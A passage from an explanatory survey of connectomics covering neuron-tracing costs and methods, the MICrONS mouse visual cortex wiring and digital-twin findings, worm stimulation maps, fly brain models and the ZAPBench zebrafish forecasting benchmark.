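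PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times as fast. That would reduce a proofreading cost of $1,000 per neuron to about $12, and $400 to about $5. Imaging at Wellcome's price adds $3 to $4 per neuron, so the total would be between $8 and $16, close to the $14 that a $1 billion budget allows. The cost would be even lower at the speed Schons quotes, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, if that refers to an hour of human work. Proofreading a whole mouse brain would then take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Motta and colleagues spent about 4,000 hours on a small block of mouse cortex in 2019, or about 120 cubic micrometres an hour.

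These savings are uncertain because the 84-fold figure comes from a preprint and from images of unusually high quality. Zanichelli and colleagues say other groups need to confirm it on other datasets. A system that assesses neurons by how typical their shapes are could also make errors on rare cell types, or on diseased tissue where real neurons have abnormal shapes.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that researchers can use a light microscope. They form a gel inside the tissue, anchor the tissue's molecules to the gel and add water, which makes the gel and tissue swell evenly. After 16-fold swelling, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate them. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, for example to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Electron microscope images are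 grey and contain little of this molecular information.

The technique is precise enough to trace neurons, but it is still slow. LICONN, a 2025 version, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope at its best average speed. However, LICONN uses a standard microscope model, so a laboratory could afford more of these microscopes. A faster system, ExA-SPIM, has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution of 250 nanometres at best is too coarse to trace every neuron. Size is another difficulty, since a mouse brain expanded 16-fold in every direction would fill about two litres.

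Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. The researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain for a few proteins at a time until they can read every cell's barcode. If an axon disappears at a damaged section, software can find it again hundreds of micrometres away by matching its barcode. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single-colour label.

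Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible codes. In a mouse brain, about 270 neurons would share each code on average. Software can still distinguish them if it also uses the neurons' shapes and positions, because two cells with the same code will usually be far apart. Getting the genes for these proteins into every neuron is harder. A recent virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, and the method doesn't help trace neurons that have no barcode.

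Connectome-seq (2026) maps connections between neurons without tracing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gives each neuron an RNA barcode and uses specialised proteins to carry copies of it to the cell's synapses. The researchers separate the synapses from the rest of the tissue and sequence the RNA in each one. If a synapse contains the barcodes of neurons A and B, those two neurons are connected.

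The group mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that links the pons, in the brainstem, to the cerebellum, and found connections between cell types not previously known to be directly linked in the adult brain. Electron microscopy can also map thousands of connections at once at the level of single synapses, though far more slowly, despite Zhao's claim that no other technology can. Sequencing is cheap enough to compare many brains, such as those at different stages of a disease, but it doesn't show a neuron's shape or where on the cell a synapse sits. It also misses any connection where one of the barcodes fails to arrive. Zhao hopes to map a whole mouse brain eventually, which would require mapping about 70,000 times as many neurons.

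### Plans for a whole mouse brain

The main public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

Two of its projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 percent of a mouse brain, which is ten times the size of the largest mouse map so far, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. One is a $33 million project led by Harvard, which is working on the hippocampus and expects to produce about 25 petabytes of images. Changes in NIH funding priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected it, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support. The other, run by the Allen Institute,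 a research organisation in Seattle, covers a loop between the cortex and deeper regions and received about $6.1 million for its first year. The institute plans to run two 91-beam microscopes in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, at least twice as many as the more optimistic calculation gives for a four-year scan.

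None of these grants pays for a whole brain. In 2023, Wellcome estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. In an essay, Schons, who co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron, although elsewhere in the essay he estimates that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, and nobody has yet used any of them to map every neuron in a whole mammalian brain. E11 Bio's barcoded sample would have to be 50,000 times as large to cover a whole mouse brain.

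Live Science reports that the researchers behind the male fly map plan to map two smaller brains next, those of the larval zebrafish and the adult *Danionella*, another small fish.

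## The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex

The largest mouse wiring map so far covers about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Before cutting the tissue, researchers imaged the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. For some neurons, they therefore know both what the neuron responded to and which other cells it contacted. Recording neurons and then mapping their wiring is called functional connectomics.

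The dataset comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to improve machine learning by studying the algorithms of the cortex. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) recalls in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* that in 1979 Francis Crick used almost this experiment as his example of the impossible. He wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons.

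### Fourteen scans of one mouse

The researchers operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight and chose one male, based on how well the surgery and later tissue preparation had gone. His excitatory neurons made the calcium indicator GCaMP6s. Over six days in March 2018, at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, he stood on a treadmill with his head fixed under a two-photon microscope and his left eye facing a screen.

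Each scan included about 84 minutes of video. Of these, 64 minutes were ten-second natural clips from feature films such as *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*, sports footage and computer-generated scenes. The other 20 minutes were synthetic moving patterns, which help to show what orientation or direction of movement a neuron responds to most strongly. Six of the natural clips appeared ten times in every scan, so the researchers could check which neurons responded reliably.

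The researchers used a microscope to film a block 1.2 millimetres long, 1.1 wide and 0.5 deep. The block lies where the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex, meets three higher visual areas. They chose this spot to capture connections between areas.

The often-quoted figure of 75,000 recorded neurons is a total over 14 scans. In each scan the microscope filmed two to four depths, between six and ten times a second, and the team then moved to other depths for the next scan. Software picked out 115,372 cell bodies across all the scans. Many neurons appeared in more than one scan, and after removing the duplicates the MICrONS Consortium estimates that it recorded 75,909 different neurons. The average number recorded at once was

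115,372 ÷ 14 ≈ 8,200.

That is 0.012 to 0.016 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. Demas and colleagues recorded over a hundred times as many neurons at once, but they recorded more slowly and did not map the wiring afterwards.

As in the brain-wide map of the mouse, pooling means that most pairs of neurons were never recorded together. If every scan had captured the average number of cells, the microscope would have filmed at most a sixth of the possible pairs at the same time. Researchers can still compare what any two neurons responded to, because the mouse saw many of the same clips in every scan. The main findings about wiring rely on such comparisons, which do not need simultaneous recording but do require the mouse's responses to have stayed similar over six days. The mouse may have been more alert in some scans than others, and the consortium advises using the treadmill and pupil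 measurements to correct for this.

### From the recordings to the wiring

After the last scan, the mouse travelled by overnight air freight to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where researchers fixed and stained his brain. They cut a block of the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, with people on shift around the clock to stop the machine if it began to lose slices. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

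The team left out one end of the block, where it had lost several consecutive slices, once because the knife bumped into the tissue. The rest measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living brain, a volume of 0.93 cubic millimetres. A knife change partway through the slicing divides it into two parts, with about 65 and 35 percent of the slices. A group at Princeton traced the cells in each part separately, and the paper describes proofreading only in the larger part.

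This division explains why sources disagree about the number of neurons. The figure of 84,035 is the number of neurons that the team has separated from one another in the larger part. If the smaller part is equally dense, the whole volume contains about

84,035 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 129,000 neurons.

That is close to the estimate of 120,000 on the MICrONS Consortium's website. The best figure for the whole volume is therefore about 120,000 neurons, though researchers can study only 84,035 as individual cells. The total of more than 200,000 cells also includes non-neuronal cells, such as the glia that support neurons.

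Software found 524 million synapses. The consortium tested it against 8,611 synapses marked by hand. About 96 percent of its detections were real, and it found 89 percent of the real synapses. If those rates hold throughout the volume, about 21 million of the detections are false and about 62 million real synapses are missing.

The researchers next had to find each filmed neuron in the electron microscope images. Preparing the tissue had shrunk and bent it, so they marked 2,934 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels, that they could recognise in both sets of images. A computer used these landmarks to warp one set onto the other, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres. This error is smaller than the width of a cell body but large enough to confuse close neighbours, so people checked each match by comparing the pattern of cells and blood vessels around the neuron.

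The consortium matched 15,439 neurons by hand, about a fifth of those recorded. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620 neurons, and 89 percent of these were correct when judged against the manual matches. The consortium also checked neurons that people had matched independently in two different scans. The two recordings of such a neuron usually resembled each other more than they resembled recordings of neighbouring cells, as they should if the matches are right.

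| What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cells of all kinds | over 200,000 |
| Neurons in the whole volume | about 120,000 |
| Neurons separated from one another, larger part only | 84,035 |
| Excitatory neurons recorded, all scans together | about 75,909 |
| Neurons recorded at once, on average | about 8,200 |
| Neurons matched to a recording by both automatic methods | 29,620 |
| Neurons matched to a recording by hand | 15,439 |
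| Neurons with a proofread axon | 1,433 |

Proofreading axons, the last row, is the main bottleneck. Automatic tracing works well for dendrites, and the MICrONS Consortium found that 99 percent of the synapses assigned to a neuron's dendrites belonged there. Axons are thinner, and the software often loses them. At publication, people had proofread the axons of 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons (1.7 percent), some only partially. An axon typically needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending corrections a week, so a long axon can take about two weeks.

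The software initially made many merge errors, fusing 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. One object beside a large blood vessel contained 172 neurons. People and error-detecting programs have since separated almost all of the merged neurons.

Much is still unknown about even the best-mapped cells. The paper describes one fully proofread neuron in V1 whose axon makes 1,412 synapses in the volume. Of these, 1,053 are on identifiable cells, and the other 359 are on fragments of dendrite that nobody has connected to a cell body. Only 365 of the 1,412 synapses, about a quarter, are on cells with a matched recording.

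The consortium planned to release corrections every quarter, but in August 2026 its website still listed a January 2025 version as the latest public release, with the same 15,439 neurons matched by hand. A service funded by the US National Institutes of Health lets researchers elsewhere ask the project to proofread the cells they need.

### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

The six repeated clips total one minute of video, a small sample of what a visual neuron might respond to. The researchers therefore trained an artificial network, which they call a digital twin, to imitate the recorded neurons and predict their responses to videos the mouse had never seen. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) presents the model behind the twin.

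The network has a shared core and a separate output for each neuron. The researchers first trained the core on recordings from eight other mice that watched natural videos, and it learned a set of 512 visual features that help to predict activity in the visual cortex. They then froze the core and fitted the outputs to the MICrONS mouse. For each neuron, the network learned a position on the screen and 512 weights. Its prediction at any moment is essentially a weighted sum,

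predicted activity = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₁₂f₅₁₂,

where f₁ to f₅₁₂ are the strengths of the features at the neuron's position and w₁ to w₅₁₂ are its weights. The position describes where the neuron looks, and the weights describe what it looks for.

The MICrONS Consortium reports that the model also predicted responses to kinds of video it had not been trained on, including moving dots and noise patterns, and that experiments in living mice confirmed those predictions.

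Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, ran further tests in other mice to find out how well the twin predicts which neurons respond alike. In three mice, they measured the similarity of neurons' responses directly with 30 clips, each shown ten times, and used the result as a benchmark. A twin of each mouse, which was not trained on these clips, came closer to the benchmark than a direct measurement with only six clips, the number available in the MICrONS recordings. In another test, the twin's estimate of a neuron's preferred orientation was within 20 degrees of the measured one for 95 percent of the neurons with a clear preference.

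These results are for groups of neurons, and the fit to a single neuron can be much worse. Ding and colleagues included a neuron if the correlation between its predicted and average measured responses was above 0.2, a level that accounts for only 4 percent of the variation. They repeated their analysis for neurons with better and worse predictions, and the main results barely changed.

The twin models neural responses and contains no information about wiring. Researchers can read all of its weights, but the weights do not represent synapses, and Ding and colleagues say they treat the twin as a black box. Two brains with different circuits could in principle have the same twin if their neurons responded to videos in the same way.

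### Neurons that respond alike connect more often

Several earlier studies had found that excitatory neurons in V1 are more likely to connect if they respond to similar things, a pattern called like-to-like wiring. Most of these studies covered few cells in one layer of one area. In 2016, according to the MICrONS Consortium, Lee and colleagues mapped connections among 29 neurons with known preferences. Ding and colleagues had data on 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that receive synapses from them.

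Two neurons might connect more often simply because they are neighbours, and neighbours in the cortex often respond alike. To separate these explanations, Ding and colleagues compared three groups of cells for each of the 148 neurons:

- cells that receive a synapse from the neuron
- cells with a dendrite that passes within 5 micrometres of the neuron's axon but receives no synapse from it
- other cells in the same region, whose dendrites never come that close.

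They used the twin to predict neurons' responses to 250 new ten-second clips, and measured the similarity of two neurons by how strongly their predicted responses correlated. Showing a live mouse each clip ten times would have taken about seven hours.

Connected cells responded most like the sending neuron, cells that its axon passed without connecting to were less similar, and the remaining cells were the least similar. An axon therefore tends to run towards cells that respond like its own neuron, and to connect preferentially to the most similar of the cells it passes. This held within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. The main advance over earlier work is showing this pattern in connections between areas.

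Synapses are rare even where an axon and a dendrite run close together. Ding and colleagues counted between 0.8 and 1.6 synapses per millimetre of dendrite within reach of an axon, depending on the areas involved. The rate is higher between neurons with similar responses, but most such neighbours still do not connect, so nobody could reconstruct the wiring from the recordings alone.

Similarity is also only weakly correlated with the size of a synapse, a common proxy for its strength. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032, which accounts for 0.1 percent of the variation. Their P value for 6,608 connected pairs would fit a correlation nearer 0.12, perhaps because that analysis first adjusted for how far the two cells ran side by side, but even 0.12 accounts for less than 2 percent. With so many pairs, a very small effect can be highly statistically significant.

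The digital twin represents the part of the screen a neuron responds to separately from the visual features it prefers, so Ding and colleagues could test how each property relates to wiring. Axons ran closer to cells that shared either property with the axon's own neuron. Among the cells within an axon's reach, a shared feature preference made a synapse more likely, but responding to the same part of the screen generally did not. Ding and colleagues suggest that learning strengthens individual synapses between cells that are often active together. The map captures one adult brain at a single point in time, so it cannot show how the synapses formed.

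Ding and colleagues also found that, in three of the four types of connection they tested, a neuron's targets resembled each other more than its preference for cells similar to itself would explain. They calculated the expected resemblance by simulating a network that followed only this pairwise preference.

Within the upper layers of V1, connected neurons preferred similar orientations, as expected, but unlike in earlier studies, so did unconnected neurons. Ding and colleagues think this is because this small patch of cortex happens to contain many cells with the same preferred orientation. They again found like-to-like wiring when they repeated the main analysis with responses measured in the mouse instead of the twin's predictions, so the finding does not depend on the twin.

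To explore how like-to-like wiring might be useful, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Training made connections between similar units more common. Deleting those connections reduced the network's accuracy more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This suggests that like-to-like wiring is useful, but the evidence comes from a simple artificial network. Nobody could run the same test on the mouse, because researchers could map its connections only after it died.

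Companion studies used the map to sort cells into types. One showed that the shape of the cell body and nucleus is enough to tell many types apart, which helps classify neurons that are cut off at the edge of the volume. Others found that inhibitory neurons connect to their targets much more selectively than expected from their position, and linked one inhibitory type to data on gene activity.

### What the dataset leaves out

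All the wiring data come from one mouse. Ding and colleagues treated pairs of neurons as independent samples, so their statistics show how firmly the rule holds in this animal but don't measure differences between animals. The basic rule in V1 is better supported, since earlier studies found it in other mice. The results for connections between areas still need to be tested in a second mouse.

In flies, many cell types consist of a single pair of neurons that researchers can recognise in every animal, so a map of one fly is useful for experiments on another. According to the MICrONS Consortium's tutorial, cells in the mouse cortex have no such one-to-one counterparts in other mice. Thousands of cells can belong to one type and still respond to different things, so researchers have to record and map the same mouse. A map of a second mouse would not simply fill the gaps in the first.

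At 0.93 cubic millimetres, the volume is also about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. Axons that leave the block are cut off at its edge, and axons that enter it come from unidentified cells. Many axon reconstructions are incomplete inside the block too. For a typical neuron among the 84 whose axons Ding and colleagues had proofread most thoroughly, 43 percent of axon ends were places where proofreaders could not follow the axon any further, not counting ends at the edge. For dendrites the figure was 1 percent. A missing connection in the map is therefore weak evidence that two cells were unconnected. Ding and colleagues point out that some of their "unconnected" cells probably were connected, which would make the real like-to-like effect stronger than the one they measured.

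The recordings cover only excitatory neurons in layers 2 to 5, so they miss the activity of inhibitory neurons and of the deepest layer. In the deeper recorded layers, light from neighbouring cells also contaminates the signal. The consortium calls the dataset a first draft and says that meeting Crick's challenge would take a complete wiring diagram and recordings of most cells at single-spike resolution, which calcium imaging does not provide.

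Nobody measured how strong the synapses were, and their size is only an indirect sign of strength. It is also harder to tell whether a synapse excites or inhibits when it comes from one of the many axon fragments without a cell body. Like many other connectomes, this one does not show gap junctions reliably.

The last limit is that researchers learned which neurons were connected years after recording them, when they could no longer show the mouse another video or silence one of its cells. They can simulate new experiments on the digital twin, but the results are predictions. Experiments in other mice can test whether those predictions hold for visual cortex in general, but researchers can no longer test them in the neurons whose wiring is known.

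## Whether wiring and recordings predict what a circuit does

Researchers can no longer record from a brain once they have sliced it, but they may still be able to calculate from the wiring how its neurons behaved. This has worked well for some circuits in the fruit fly. Models built from the fly's connectome have correctly predicted which neurons detect motion and which make the fly extend its mouthparts. Predictions for the worm *C. elegans*, whose connectome was mapped first, have been poor. The fly tests were easier because most checked only whether or how a neuron responds, while the worm test compared the size of every response.

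### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome often doesn't show how strong a synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits, partly because some neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, give the example of starburst amacrine cells in the mammalian retina, which release both GABA, usually inhibitory, and acetylcholine, usually excitatory. The worm neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because it also signals through neuropeptides.

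The connectome also omits each cell's own properties, such as its firing threshold and how quickly it reacts. Suppose neurons A and B detect objects at neighbouring points in space, and both excite neuron C, which fires only when their signals arrive together. If A is slower than B, C responds to an object that passes A's point first, because A's delayed signal then arrives at the same time as B's. If B is slower, the same wiring makes C respond to movement in the opposite direction.

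A connectome also does not show signals carried by neuropeptides or the results of learning, which can leave some synapses with no effect. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022, preprint) cite the fly's head compass, a circuit that tracks which way the animal is facing. The circuit contains many anatomical connections, but after learning, only some of them work.

Even two neurons can behave in very different ways with the same wiring. Suppose A and B each have a synapse on the other, and that outside input alone would make A fire 10 times a second and B 8 times. Each spike per second in one neuron lowers the other's rate by w. The rates a and b can then settle only where

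a = max(0, 10 − w × b) and b = max(0, 8 − w × a),

since a firing rate cannot fall below zero.

| Effect of the synapses | Rate of A | Rate of B | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inhibition (w = 0.5) | 8 | 4 | Both fire, A more than B |
| Strong inhibition (w = 2) | 10 or 0 | 0 or 8 | Whichever fires first silences the other |
| Weak excitation (w = −0.5) | 18.7 | 17.3 | Each makes the other fire more |

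With strong inhibition, the pair works as a simple memory. If B fires first, it keeps A silent even though A receives more input. All three circuits have the same wiring diagram.

Very different synaptic strengths can also produce much the same activity. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares simulated networks of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The main cells behaved similarly in four of them, but the synaptic strengths differed widely, and in one network a cell type never fired. A model that matches some of a circuit's activity may therefore have the wrong synaptic strengths.

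### Stimulating worm neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues directly measured the effect of one neuron on another. They engineered worms in which every neuron made a calcium indicator and a protein system that activates the cell under light. Every 30 seconds they aimed a neuron-sized laser spot at one cell for up to half a second and filmed how the other neurons in the head responded. Coloured markers let them identify the neurons and so combine results from different animals.

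Randi and colleagues had to combine data from many worms, because a session of at most 40 minutes allows about 80 stimulations and the head has 188 neurons. Their map pools 113 worms and covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, which is 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head, counting A's effect on B and B's effect on A separately. They measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. About 65 of these (5 percent) could still be false positives. The true number of functional connections is probably higher, because many other pairs responded inconsistently across trials. About 11 percent of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that was already active.

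As expected, neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, a separate test indicated that stimulating the first neuron had no meaningful effect on the second.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues modeled the whole network to see what its wiring predicts. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and the signs from gene activity, then stimulated each neuron in the model. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model predicted the sizes of the responses poorly. Its R² was below zero, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding new connections, agreement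 improved but was still poor. Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing and other cell properties.

Another part comes from signals that travel outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other transmitters. In normal worms, stimulating the neuron RID activated three types of neuron on which it has no synapses. The shortest indirect routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the neurons' responses to RID were weaker or absent.

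The team found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs make up only 4 percent of the functional connections, but the count leaves out pairs that communicate both through synapses and outside them. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly, so neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch between wiring and responses.

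The map was more successful at predicting spontaneous activity. Randi and colleagues filmed other worms without stimulating them and measured which neurons tended to be active together. Predictions based on the measured effects matched these patterns better than synapse counts or the model built from the connectome did.

The researchers held the worms still during imaging in these experiments, and worms of this strain crawled at less than a fifth of the usual speed when free to move. Responses varied between trials and animals, and sometimes switched between excitation and inhibition.

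### Why the worm map is closer to a table of weights

The worm's connectome mostly shows which neurons could affect each other. Randi and colleagues measured the size and direction of those effects, which a weight specifies for two artificial units. For each response, they calculated a kernel, a function that converts the activity of the stimulated neuron into that of the responding one. They point out in the preprint that a simulation can take the strengths, signs and timing of the effects directly from these kernels.

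The map still differs from a table of weights because it includes effects that pass through other neurons. Suppose A affects B with a strength of 0.5, B affects C with a strength of 0.5, and A has no synapse on C. Raising A's activity by 1 raises B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.25, so the map shows a connection from A to C. If W is the table of direct weights in a simple linear network, and activity dies away after each disturbance, the table of total effects is

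E = W + W² + W³ + …,

where W² covers routes with two steps, W³ covers routes with three, and so on. With a complete and exact E, researchers could work backwards to the direct weights:

W = I − (I + E)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. In the worm, a third of the entries are missing, the rest are noisy, and real neurons are not linear. Randi and colleagues think that recovering the direct connections might require clearer signals than theirs. In an artificial network, researchers already have W and can find the total effects by running the network.

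The map is already useful for testing models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulated circuit for forward and backward movement. The modellers stimulated its neurons one by one to produce a comparable map.

Larger brains would require far more experiments. At one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of a mouse's 50 to 70 million neurons once would take 48 to 67 years, and researchers would also need to record all the other neurons each time. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests a possible shortcut. In its model of the fly brain, activity is split among small groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If living flies work the same way, experimenters could study each group separately. According to the paper, perturbation experiments are still needed to test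 how far signals actually spread.

### Two models of the fruit fly

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits that detect visual motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from several partial maps and repeated it across the eye. Data on transmitters and receptors gave the sign of each connection, but the connection strengths and the properties of the cells were unknown.

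To reduce the number of unknowns, they assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. Each cell type then needed two parameters, its speed and its resting voltage, and each connection between types needed one, the strength of a single synapse. This left 734 parameters to find, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

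Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, which they assumed was the circuit's function, rather than by fitting the model to recordings. A second network converted the simulated neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so any comparison of past and present images had to happen in the simulated neurons.

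The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to dimming. The typical prediction across the models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the neurons feeding into them are not.

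Models with the real wiring but random parameters also predicted brightness preferences accurately, so the brightness result is limited evidence that training helped. The random models did badly on direction preferences, which depend on the relative timing of signals. Trained models that included only which cell types connect also predicted activity poorly. Good predictions therefore required both the detailed wiring and the right task. After decades of studying motion detection in flies, researchers knew what to train the model to do, but they don't know this for most circuits in a mouse's brain.

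Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons across the fly's central brain with only one free parameter, the voltage change that a single synapse causes. They took the other values from earlier studies and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. In the model, a spike from one neuron raises or lowers another's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage then leaks back towards its resting level unless it reaches the firing threshold.

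When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in one of 100 runs.

For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis extended. With the simulated neurons firing 50 times a second, the model had predicted that 11 types would cause this. Ten of them did, as did four of the 95 types it had predicted would not. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but a model that always predicted "no effect" would have been right 87 percent of the time, because only 14 types had any effect. The more informative result is that the model identified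 ten of those 14 types with one false positive.

Some of the errors have plausible explanations. Earlier experiments had shown that a cell type called Usnea helps start feeding, but the model predicted no such role. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells themselves had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also failed to predict the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else has activated it.

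The same model also worked on a separate circuit. When the team activated simulated touch-sensing neurons, activity spread to a small set of neurons that control how the fly grooms its antennae. The team does not expect the model's exact firing rates to be right, but its success shows that wiring and transmitter predictions can identify many of the neurons on a path from sensation to movement. This does not contradict the poor results in the worm, because Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses.

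Models of the mouse use more kinds of data. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) simulated about 67,000 neurons of the primary visual cortex using wiring data, measurements of synapses and individual cells, and Neuropixels recordings. The model was trained only on responses to short presentations of moving stripes, but it also worked for new contrasts and natural scenes. This preprint is encouraging for models of mammals, but it does not show that wiring alone would be enough.

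### Forecasting activity across a zebrafish brain

Researchers can also try to predict a brain's activity from its past activity, without using the wiring. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) created a standard test for this, *ZAPBench*, from a recording of a zebrafish larva's brain. Harvard, Janelia and Google Research are mapping the same fish's wiring.

The calcium recording covers 71,721 neurons for two hours, measuring each one every 0.9 seconds. That is roughly 50 to 70 percent of the larva's neurons, depending on which total is right. The researchers held the fish's head still and exposed it to nine visual conditions, including flashes, darkness and drifting patterns that responded to its attempts to swim.

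A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity, which is about four seconds or four minutes, and has to predict the next 32 steps, or about half a minute. The score is the mean absolute error, the average difference between predicted and measured brightness:

error = (|p₁ − m₁| + |p₂ − m₂| + … + |pₙ − mₙ|) ÷ n,

where p is the prediction for a neuron, m is the measurement and n is the number of neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues average this over many stretches of the recording that the models have not seen. They train the models on 70 percent of the data from each of eight conditions and test them on 20 percent. The remaining 10 percent helps them choose between versions of a model. They keep the ninth condition entirely for testing.

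Raw errors are hard to compare across conditions because some conditions activate many more neurons than others. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore compare every model with two simple forecasts. One repeats each neuron's recent average activity, and the other repeats its average response to the same stimulus earlier in the session.

Most models beat both baseline forecasts on average, but the stimulus forecast was hard to beat half a minute ahead. With only four seconds of activity as input, 53 of 120 runs beat it at that range. Increasing the input to four minutes improved the longer forecasts and made the differences between most models small. With four seconds of input, the best model was a U-Net, a network that works directly on the three-dimensional film instead of on separate traces for each neuron. Its lead was largest for the next time step.

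The models gained little from information about other neurons. On long inputs, a simple network that forecast each neuron's activity only from its own past did about as well as models that combined neurons. The neurons could still influence one another, because many signals can pass between them in 0.9 seconds and calcium imaging blurs the order of those signals. The models may also have been poorly suited to finding relationships among 71,721 traces. Lueckmann and colleagues hope the fish's connectome will help by showing which neurons are connected.

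Later in 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* applied automated programming to the benchmark. The system searched through many versions of forecasting programs, using their scores to guide improvements. One resulting model did about as well as the benchmark's models of separate traces but did not beat the best video model.

Nobody knows how low the forecasting error could go. Chance events at synapses, chemical signals and smells that the experimenters did not control all affect the fish's neurons, so even a perfect model would make some errors. A model could also forecast well without working like the fish's brain, so a good score on ZAPBench would not be enough to show that a model is what Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation, which produces a system's outputs through the same internal causes. They call a model that only reproduces the outputs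 a simulation.

### How many neurons to record when the wiring is known

If wiring alone is not enough and recording every neuron is impossible, researchers could combine a connectome with recordings of some neurons. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of when this works. They train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which represents the brain. Both have the same connections, but the student starts with different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses, because a connectome does not reveal those values.

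Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student network can often perform the same task as the teacher network with different internal activity. According to a talk abstract about the theory on World Wide, a neuroscience seminar website, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity, so that the student's unrecorded neurons also behave like the teacher's.

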